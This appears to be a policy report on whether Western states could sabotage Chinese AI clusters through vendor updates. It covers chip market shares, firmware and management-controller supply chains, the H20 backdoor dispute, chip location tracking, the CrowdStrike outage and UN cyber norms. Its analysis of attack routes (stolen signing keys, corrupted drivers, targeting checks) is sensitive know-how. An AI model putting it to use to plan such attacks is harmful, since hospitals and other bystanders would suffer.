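Chinese clusters can depend on Western technology in very different ways, and some parts are Western only in design. The Chinese chip maker Hygon, for example, sells processors based on a design that the American company AMD licensed to a joint venture in 2016. AMD stopped passing on technology after the US government restricted Hygon in 2019, so an intruder in AMD's build system would have no way to send code to a Hygon server.

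Other parts still need Western updates. An NVIDIA chip in Beijing runs on drivers and firmware that NVIDIA writes and signs. But the cluster's staff download the updates themselves, and can test, postpone or refuse them.

A vendor's reach is most direct when software on the machine regularly connects to the vendor's servers or accepts commands from them, as with M.E.Doc, ASUS Live Update and Viasat's modems.

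Most of the known attacks depended on direct contact with the target's systems. SolarWinds did in part, because customers could choose when to install Orion but the backdoor needed an internet connection to receive commands. In a cluster without one, a corrupted driver could still do damage on a date set in advance, but the attackers could not choose new targets, call off the attack or find out whether it had worked.

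### Whose AI chips are in Chinese data centres?

The best recent figures come from the market-research company IDC, as reported in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). They cover accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026. Accelerators are the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models.

| Supplier | Share of shipments in China |
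|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 34% (678,000 chips) |
| Huawei | 28% (572,000 chips) |
| T-Head, owned by Alibaba | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |
| All others | About 19% |

NVIDIA's shipments fell by 44% in a year, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, put the company's market share at about 95% before the US export controls. ABC News' version of that report, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), described Huawei as already in the lead, but IDC's later count for the same months still put NVIDIA first.

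More than half of the accelerators shipped were not graphics processors (GPUs), the type NVIDIA makes. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), these non-GPU accelerators numbered 1.016 million, and Chinese manufacturers dominate the group. The Chinese suppliers write their own drivers, so a corrupted NVIDIA driver would not reach their chips.

Data centres keep chips for several years, so the mix of installed chips changes more slowly than the mix of new shipments. If 678,000 chips represent a fall of 44%, NVIDIA shipped about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. Over those two half-years, it shipped about 1.9 million chips in China, compared with roughly 0.9 million from Huawei. Including chips bought earlier, when NVIDIA had almost the whole market, would widen the gap.

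These figures count chips, not computing power, and they don't show what each chip is used for. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips are gaining ground generally, while NVIDIA still leads in training the most advanced models. Under the MAIM proposal, a rival would most want to sabotage that training, so NVIDIA's update channel probably matters more than its share of shipments suggests. The channel may not stay this important. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* a forecast that Huawei and Cambricon would come to dominate China's AI servers, although Cambricon was still fourth in IDC's count.

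### The other layers of a cluster

IDC's figures don't cover the equipment around the accelerators, and no Chinese operator is known to have published a full list of a large cluster's parts and how each gets its updates. The table therefore lists typical suppliers but not their shares.

| Layer | Foreign sources | Chinese alternatives | Usual route for foreign updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | NVIDIA | Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon | The operator downloads them |
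| Processors | Intel, AMD | Huawei, Hygon | Through the server maker or operating system |
| Boot firmware | AMI, Insyde, Phoenix | Byosoft | Through the server maker |
| Management controllers | ASPEED chips; AMI and OpenBMC software | Huawei's openUBMC software; Alibaba's CMU610 chip | Through the server maker |
| Network | NVIDIA, Broadcom | Huawei, H3C | The operator downloads them, or the switch maker includes them |
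| Storage | Seagate, Western Digital, Samsung | Huawei, YMTC | The operator or server maker installs them |
| Operating system | Foreign versions of Linux, such as Ubuntu | openEuler, Kylin | The internet, or an internal copy |
| AI frameworks | PyTorch | MindSpore, PaddlePaddle | The internet, or an internal copy |

The choice of processor tends to depend on the accelerator. Huawei combines its Ascend accelerators with its own Kunpeng processors, which use the instruction set of the British company Arm. Servers with NVIDIA accelerators usually have Intel or AMD processors. Intel's corrections for processor faults normally reach a Chinese server through the company that made the server or its operating system, and Intel does not connect to the machine.

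Many large NVIDIA clusters also use NVIDIA's network cards and switches. Huawei and H3C make switches for domestic clusters, but a Chinese-branded switch can contain an American chip. An attacker who corrupted the chip supplier's code would have to wait for the switch maker to include that code in its own release.

Storage is the hardest layer to make entirely Chinese. Chinese companies make flash drives, but only three companies, two American and one Japanese, still make hard disks in large numbers. A Seagate disk in a Huawei server does not contact Seagate, however. The Equation Group showed that a spy could rewrite disk firmware, but it first had to break into each computer.

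### openUBMC and Alibaba's management chip

China has made visible progress in replacing Western baseboard management controllers (BMCs). Huawei started openUBMC, an open-source BMC software project, drawing on more than 20 years of building servers. Like other BMC software, it lets staff control many servers from one console, according to the project's introduction (openUBMC, 2025).

Manufacturers are already selling openUBMC. At a Huawei developer conference in May 2025, Henan Kunlun Technology presented a commercial deployment on servers with Kunpeng and Ascend chips, according to a conference report by openUBMC (2025). Several other Chinese companies described how they test the software or build components for it. The report does not give the number of servers that run openUBMC, so its share of Chinese AI clusters is unknown.

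Alibaba has gone further and designed the BMC chip itself. Alibaba Cloud, its computing division, says one vendor, presumably the Taiwanese company ASPEED, has about 90% of the market for such chips. It also counts 98 BMC chips in NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack-sized AI system whose many circuit boards each need their own. A cluster of these racks therefore has far more BMCs to update and protect than a cluster of older servers.

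Alibaba's chip, the CMU610, runs security firmware on one of its two processor cores and ordinary management software on the other, so a fault in the management software should not give an attacker control of the security core. Alibaba says the chip cuts the cost of each controller by about 80% and its power use by about 70%. It is unclear how many of the company's servers contain the chip.

The software on the CMU610 is much less Chinese than the chip. Alibaba kept more than 90% of OpenBMC's code, which American companies also use, and moved it to Zephyr, another international open-source project. Alibaba's version may share some of the flaws that runZero found in OpenBMC, depending on which parts of the code it includes and how quickly Alibaba applies fixes.

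Huawei's openUBMC software supports IPMI, the management standard whose password weakness researchers identified in 2013, so servers with IPMI switched on may be as exposed as Western servers. Replacing a Western controller removes the Western vendor's update channel, but an intelligence service could still look for flaws in its Chinese replacement, as Moore's team did with Huawei and H3C devices.

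### UBIOS

UBIOS is a Chinese boot firmware standard meant to replace UEFI. Thirteen Chinese companies and institutes drafted it, including Huawei and the firmware supplier Byosoft, and the Global Computing Consortium, an industry body, announced it in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China releases 'UBIOS' standard to replace UEFI* reports that the drafters started again from the older BIOS specification because they considered UEFI and its shared code, EDK II, bloated. They also wanted better support for servers that combine different kinds of processor, and for processors that do not use the Intel and AMD instruction set.

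UBIOS is only a standard, so suppliers still have to write firmware that follows it, and server makers have to test that firmware on each model. Tom's Hardware said it was uncertain whether UBIOS would be widely adopted. Nothing public shows it running in a large AI cluster, and servers bought before the standard existed will probably keep UEFI until their owners replace them.

One clear security benefit of UBIOS would be that firmware written without EDK II would not contain the network-boot flaw disclosed in October 2026. But the new code would have new flaws, and fewer people outside China would be looking for them.

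### The H20 dispute

The US and Chinese governments have both treated NVIDIA's chips as a possible means of control. The H20 is a less powerful accelerator that NVIDIA designed to comply with US export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip.

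Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement, which cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator also mentioned that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to report their location. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and activate them with special signals. The ministry suggested that people in highly confidential positions could use Chinese chips and operating systems.

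Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that NVIDIA denied its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a later statement quoted in heise's *Nvidia's response to China*, NVIDIA's security chief, David Reber, said the chips had no kill switches or spyware either. He opposed adding a kill switch because it would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

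The summons was milder than much of the coverage implied. A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and the regulator did not open a formal security review. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, and operators of critical infrastructure in China had to stop buying its products. Private companies became more cautious too.

The regulator does not appear to have published any technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Iran does not appear to have published any for its claim about American routers either, though it at least said that equipment had failed. China also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases of the H20, since its government was promoting domestic chips. The accusation could still be true, but NVIDIA's denial is more credible until someone produces evidence.

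Even if NVIDIA has never designed a kill switch, an intruder who gained control of its build and signing systems could release firmware that disabled its chips. The attack would work on any cluster whose operator installed the firmware. Reber's argument against kill switches, that they create a single point of failure, also applies to a vendor's signing keys.

### Location checks in late 2026

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, the proposal that alarmed the regulator, in May 2025 to combat smuggling. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill as drafted would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. Under the strictest option, a GPU would signal its location when it came online.

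In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could do it. He had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions.

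NVIDIA already had a similar tool, Fleet Intelligence. It announced the tool in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor chips across several data centres, and the tool could also show which country the chips were in (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer companies that buy its chips and rent out the computing power. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs, less than a sixth of the number NVIDIA shipped to China in the first half of the year.

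A small program that customers install on their servers collects information about the chips' health, integrity and identity. The system combines this with message travel times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within a millisecond can be at most about 100 kilometres away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not one building from another.

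Being able to check a chip's location does not give anyone the power to shut it down remotely. The published descriptions of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence mention collecting data but not sending commands to disable chips. The program's source code is also public, so customers can inspect it, as Martin (2026) explains in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

Like SolarWinds Orion, however, Fleet Intelligence is a monitoring program that runs in many organisations and reports on their equipment. An attacker who corrupted a Fleet Intelligence update might reach servers at many cloud companies. The danger would depend on what rights the program has on each server and whether it updates automatically.

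On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably among the three, because it had been one of three bills under consideration for the defence package. None of them had become law by early December, and the United States was still allowing the older H200 into China case by case.

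### China's limits on foreign products

China's own restrictions now reduce Western vendors' reach as much as America's do. Chinese companies need approval to import even the NVIDIA chips that the United States allows, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). Beijing was already encouraging companies to use domestic chips by the time President Trump agreed to sales of the H200. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that China had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that received state money, and had told those in early construction to remove any already installed.

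Foreign security software may be a more important target of these restrictions than chips. It runs with high privileges and is in constant contact with its vendors, so it is more like the products attackers have used in the past than an accelerator is. In January 2026 Reuters reported, again from unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point. Removing it would close several direct connections from Chinese networks to Western vendors. It is unclear how many AI companies used these products or have since removed them.

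### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies have also rented NVIDIA chips in other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia. In these data centres the cloud provider controls everything beneath the customer's own software, including the drivers, firmware and baseboard management controllers (BMCs), so the customer cannot refuse an NVIDIA update or check a BMC.

A new American rule is likely to shrink this arrangement. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and is meant to stop companies using foreign data centres to get around chip export limits, according to BIS (2026), the US export-control agency. A data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China now needs a licence for its advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia,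 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

The threshold is 12 million points on the US government's scale of processing performance, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach it. They would fill fewer than 100 ordinary AI servers, far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

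Faisal reports, citing The Information, that NVIDIA has also begun asking neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates chips. With these lists and Fleet Intelligence, the company could know where many of the rented chips are and who is using them. An attacker who stole that information would have much of what the ASUS hackers needed to choose their targets.

The United States hardly needs to hack these clusters, because it can refuse a licence, and the provider then has to stop serving the Chinese customer or risk punishment. This could delay a Chinese project until it finds other computing power, but it does not damage any equipment, and the customer may have weeks to copy its work elsewhere. A secret attack would make more sense for a government that wanted to spoil a model without its developers noticing.

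### How much reach remains?

| Kind of cluster | Western updates | Direct contact by Western vendors | Remaining reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older NVIDIA clusters in China | Several important layers | Probably little, if operators keep internal copies | Moderate, and falling |
| New domestic clusters | A few parts, such as disks | Probably very little | Low |
| Rented computing abroad | Most layers, through the provider | More than in China, and growing | High, but the US rule may reduce it |

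The estimates in the table are judgements, because operators do not publish how they manage updates. The estimates for older NVIDIA clusters are the most uncertain. Their owners can freeze the drivers and firmware at versions they trust, but they would then miss later fixes and support for new software. Owners of smuggled chips may have frozen some firmware already, since they would have trouble getting updates from NVIDIA's support portal.

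An attack on a Western vendor would reach almost nothing in a fully domestic cluster. But the attacker could break into a Chinese vendor instead, much as the GRU attacked Ukraine through a Ukrainian company. The NSA's leaked catalogue included implants for Huawei network equipment, so American intelligence has at least studied how to get into the company's products.

Using one domestic supplier for many layers could even let such an attack reach more of a cluster. Huawei can provide a cluster's accelerators, processors, switches, management software and operating system. An intruder with deep access to Huawei's build systems might reach them all, whereas a cluster from several suppliers would require several operations. Breaking into Huawei would probably be harder than breaking into an American company, because American intelligence could not ask Huawei for help, and Huawei has had good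 reason to expect an attack since the catalogue became public in 2013.

### Shared open-source code

Even a cluster with no Western parts would contain a lot of open-source code written by people around the world. openEuler is a Linux distribution. Many Chinese developers use PyTorch, which began at Meta, and Huawei supplies an add-on that lets it run on Ascend chips. Alibaba's controller uses OpenBMC, and most existing boot firmware uses EDK II.

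No government can cut off access to code that is already public, and Chinese companies can keep their own copies. But they still need fixes from the original projects, unless they find and repair every flaw themselves. Any new code they import could contain something malicious. In December 2022, an attacker put a malicious component where the test version of PyTorch would download it, and it stole data from users' machines for five days before the maintainers removed it.

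Shared code is a less attractive target for a state attacker than a vendor's private update channel. Anyone can inspect shared code, so a planted flaw could be found at any time. AI models have also made inspecting code much faster, as the two separate discoveries of the EDK II flaw showed in 2026. Nor can an attacker easily limit the flaw to China, since one that an American agency planted in Linux or OpenBMC would reach American clusters too.

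## Who else would be harmed by an attack on an AI cluster?

An attack on an AI cluster could harm people who have no connection with its owner. They would include customers of the same vendor, people who rent servers in the same building, and people who rely on a service that the cluster runs. Other people could also obtain the attacker's code.

### How the harm would spread

The largest group harmed would usually be the vendor's other customers. Hospitals, universities and data centres in allied countries use the same kinds of NVIDIA chips and drivers as AI companies. An American agency that corrupted an NVIDIA driver to damage a Chinese cluster would put American companies at risk too. China would face the same problem if it attacked American clusters this way, because its own companies still use many NVIDIA chips. The risk to those companies will fall as China replaces the chips with domestic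 ones.

An attack on a cluster would harm fewer others if the cluster used rare parts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state wants to disable a cluster of 100,000 chips by corrupting the chip maker's update. The cluster uses either a foreign chip, with 5 million in use worldwide, or a domestic one, with only 150,000. The malicious code either disables every chip or first checks whether it has reached the target, in which case it mistakenly disables one in 1,000 of the other chips.

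| | Other chips disabled, foreign chip | Other chips disabled, domestic chip |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 4.9 million | 50,000 |
| Check that fails once in 1,000 | 4,900 | 50 |

The check reduces the harm more than the chip's rarity does, but the attacker needs good information about the target to write the check. The domestic chip also gives the attacker fewer ways in, since they would have to break into the Chinese manufacturer.

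Other tenants of a data centre are at risk if the attacker targets something they share. Wiping one tenant's servers need not affect the rest, but an attack on the provider's management software or the building's cooling probably would. If the target were a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, the other tenants might be Malaysian businesses. In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), governments listed data centres, cloud services and managed service providers among the systems increasingly vulnerable to attacks with widespread consequences.

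An outage at a cluster that only trains new models mainly hurts the developer, but if the cluster runs a model that a hospital or bank uses every day, its work may stop too. The attacker may not know who these users are. Even Viasat did not know that a large German wind farm depended on its satellite service.

Finally, other people can reuse an attacker's tools. The GRU spread NotPetya with EternalBlue, which the NSA had developed and lost. An attack through an update could also leave copies of the malicious code on thousands of machines, where criminals and other governments could study it. They would have to break into the vendor themselves to send it through the same channel, but they could reuse a wiper or exploit a backdoor that nobody had removed.

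### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

An accident in 2024 showed how quickly one faulty update can crash computers. CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors computers for signs of an attack, and regularly downloads small data files that define those signs. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company released a file with 21 fields, but the program was designed for 20. Windows computers that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

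Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million machines. That is an average of about 109,000 a minute. The affected machines were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

Customers could choose to run an older version of Falcon itself, but they had no such control over the data files. An organisation's computers could therefore crash even if it carefully tested each new version. The operator of an AI cluster could be exposed in the same way if it installs drivers in stages but lets a security program update itself.

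The CrowdStrike outage led airlines to cancel or delay more than 7,000 flights over several days, and it also disrupted banks, shops and government offices. The best measurements come from hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used internet scans already set up to detect ransomware attacks, and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. One of the two scans had recorded about six failures a day over the previous fortnight, and it recorded 128 on 19 July, the day of the outage.

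The researchers identified 239 disrupted services that dealt directly with patients, including systems for viewing medical images and monitoring unborn babies. Most of the hospital services whose recovery they timed were back within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days. The researchers' scans could not show whether staff had found a workaround or whether any patient came to harm.

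Recovery took much longer than the 78 minutes because someone had to repair each crashed computer by hand, at least at first. CrowdStrike introduced an automated method on 22 July. It said more than 97% of its Windows installations were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, with the remaining 1% within normal weekly variation. These percentages appear to include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still down on 24 July was probably higher than 3%.

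Estimates of the cost differ mainly because they cover different losses.

| Source of estimate | What it covers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix, an insurance company | Direct losses of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, without Microsoft | $5.4 billion |
| CyberCube, which models cyber risk | Insured losses worldwide | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker | Insured losses worldwide | $300 million to $1 billion |
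| Delta Air Lines' chief executive | Delta's own losses | $500 million |

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) puts losses from the CrowdStrike failure at $1.9 billion in healthcare, $1.1 billion in banking and $860 million at six airlines. Manufacturers lost only $36 million. Parametrix published these figures five days after the failure, and its airline figure may be too low. About a week later, Delta's chief executive put the company's loss at $500 million (Gorelick, 2024). That would be 58% of Parametrix's total for all six airlines, though Delta was hit unusually hard.

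The estimates by CyberCube and Guy Carpenter are a poor guide to the total harm because insurance covered little of it. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) explains that policies typically pay for an interruption only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours, and many companies had recovered by then. Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* reports that people in the industry described the financial effect on insurers as negligible.

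### Why an accident is an imperfect guide

A deliberate attack could do less harm than the CrowdStrike failure, because the attacker could limit it to chosen machines. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers at hospitals and airlines alike.

An attack on as many machines as CrowdStrike's faulty update disabled would probably do more harm. CrowdStrike quickly found the fault, withdrew the file and told customers how to recover. An attacker would try to hide the cause and might obstruct the repairs, as the attackers at Viasat did. Customers would also have to get the fix from a vendor whose systems the attacker might still control.

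The CrowdStrike file did not erase or encrypt data. Guy Carpenter estimated that ransomware attacking a widely used operating system could cause insurable losses of $600 million to $2 billion, about twice its estimate for the CrowdStrike accident. Victims would have to pay for investigators, lawyers and restoring their data.

The failure is also better evidence of what could happen to bystanders than to an AI cluster, because it did not affect computers running Linux, the operating system that most AI clusters use.

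### Would people delay security updates?

An attack could harm people whose machines it never reached if it made customers distrust updates, because they might then leave known flaws open for longer. Coco, Dias and van Benthem (2022), in *Illegal*, argue that the SolarWinds hack undermined public trust in a basic security mechanism. They support this with a magazine article about SolarWinds' security practices and liability, but do not show that customers began delaying updates.

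There is better evidence that people delay updates because they fear faults. Before NotPetya, many companies had put off installing Microsoft's patch because they feared it would disrupt their other software. After the 2024 failure, CrowdStrike gave customers more control over when they receive its data files, presumably because some wanted to wait. An attack could plausibly lead people to delay updates too, but these cases do not show how large the effect would be or how long it would last.

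A short delay before installing an update can be sensible. A customer who had waited two hours to install CrowdStrike's faulty file would have avoided it, but the same wait would not have helped against the Orion backdoor, which stayed hidden for months. Guy Carpenter warns that delaying files like CrowdStrike's makes new attacks harder to detect, so waiting for days could replace a small risk with a larger one.

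Loss of trust could also hurt the attacker's own economy. If the United States sabotaged clusters through NVIDIA's updates and China discovered it, China would have proof of a backdoor, which its regulator failed to produce in 2025. Other countries would have good reason to buy chips elsewhere, even if NVIDIA didn't know about the operation.

### What the UN norm asks of states

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts proposed 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on members to follow them. Under one of them, "States should take reasonable steps to ensure the integrity of the supply chain" and should seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and the use of harmful hidden functions.

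Governments have mostly treated this as advice on protecting their own suppliers, although it sounds like a ban on corrupting updates. In 2021 another United Nations group of experts suggested that states assess supply-chain risks, certify products, share good practice and adopt national measures to prohibit hidden functions that could compromise a system. Such measures could cover a state's own spies, but the group did not say that they must.

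The 2025 report, which governments adopted by consensus, still emphasized cooperation and good practice by vendors. It also stated that the norms do not prohibit anything international law otherwise allows. A government that considers spying through updates lawful can therefore say it respects the norm.

China has emphasized different aspects of the norm's subject. Wang (2019), in *Intervention by Counselor Wang Lei, Head of Chinese Delegation, on Supply-Chain Security*, said that states should not exploit a dominant position in technology to undermine other countries' supply chains. He wanted governments to stop vendors from controlling users' devices through hidden functions or forcing users to upgrade. He also objected to using national security as a pretext for restricting trade, while the United States was campaigning against Huawei's 5G equipment. His proposals mainly targeted powerful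 vendors and their governments, and would fit China's later complaint about the H20.

*Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) describes how governments continued to disagree. Japan and Italy suggested lists of the components in each piece of software, and Singapore suggested security labels for connected devices. Russia, Iran and several others wanted a binding treaty. The United States and many of its allies replied that the real problem was that states were not following the existing norms. By 2025 governments had not agreed on any new norms, and they are continuing the discussion in a permanent UN forum that began work in 2026.

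The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of more than 150 technology companies, proposes a norm that would close the gap. States would agree not to compromise the general security of commercial products, particularly through their updates, even for espionage. This would rule out operations like SolarWinds and Flame, which makes the proposal clearer than the present norm but harder for governments with large intelligence services to accept.

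### Are these attacks indiscriminate?

The Tech Accord calls attacks on the supply chain "inherently indiscriminate". Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA quoted in Just Security, also described the targeting of SolarWinds as indiscriminate. That fairly describes who received the Orion backdoor, but the attackers then chose the few networks they entered. A lawyer's judgment of such an attack may therefore depend on whether harm begins when malicious code reaches a bystander's computer or only when it does damage.

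The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and to avoid excessive civilian harm. But the UN experts noted in 2021 that these laws apply only in armed conflict, and they wanted further study of how the laws apply to cyber operations. Sabotage of an AI project in peacetime would fall under other rules, such as those on sovereignty, intervention and the use of force.

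Scholars disagree about how those rules apply to SolarWinds. Coco and colleagues argue that an operation can be illegal because of its methods or effects even if its purpose was spying, and that SolarWinds probably was illegal. They acknowledge that states dispute whether sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right, and whether an intrusion that causes no physical damage can violate it. In *Not Illegal*, Eichensehr (2022) concludes from the public facts that SolarWinds probably did not violate existing international law. She notes that the United States condemned the operation without calling it illegal.

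Destroying AI chips would be easier to condemn than the SolarWinds spying, because the damage would be physical. Wiping a cluster's disks is a less clear case, since lawyers disagree about whether a loss of function counts as damage. Secretly spoiling a model might be even harder to classify.

Hospitals have some protection under another UN norm, which is that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law. Because the norm covers only intentional damage, a government could argue that it had aimed at an AI cluster and disabled the hospitals by mistake.

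### Would a physical strike be worse?

A supporter of sabotage could reply that a cyberattack may harm fewer people than a physical strike. Bombing a data centre could kill its staff, and missiles sometimes hit the wrong building. The missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 did far more harm than the cyberattack on Stryker that Handala described as retaliation for it.

The case for preferring a cyberattack to a physical strike is strongest if the cyberattack stays within one cluster and makes a strike unnecessary, but neither is certain. A strike on a remote data centre might kill dozens of people but leave every hospital's computers working, while a corrupted driver could disrupt hundreds of hospitals in a morning. Cyberattacks can also make physical attacks easier, as in the American strikes on Iran in June 2025.

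A government that wanted to spare bystanders would do better to take over the target's own management system than to corrupt a vendor's update, because commands sent through that system would reach only the machines it controls. However, the government would have to break into each cluster separately.
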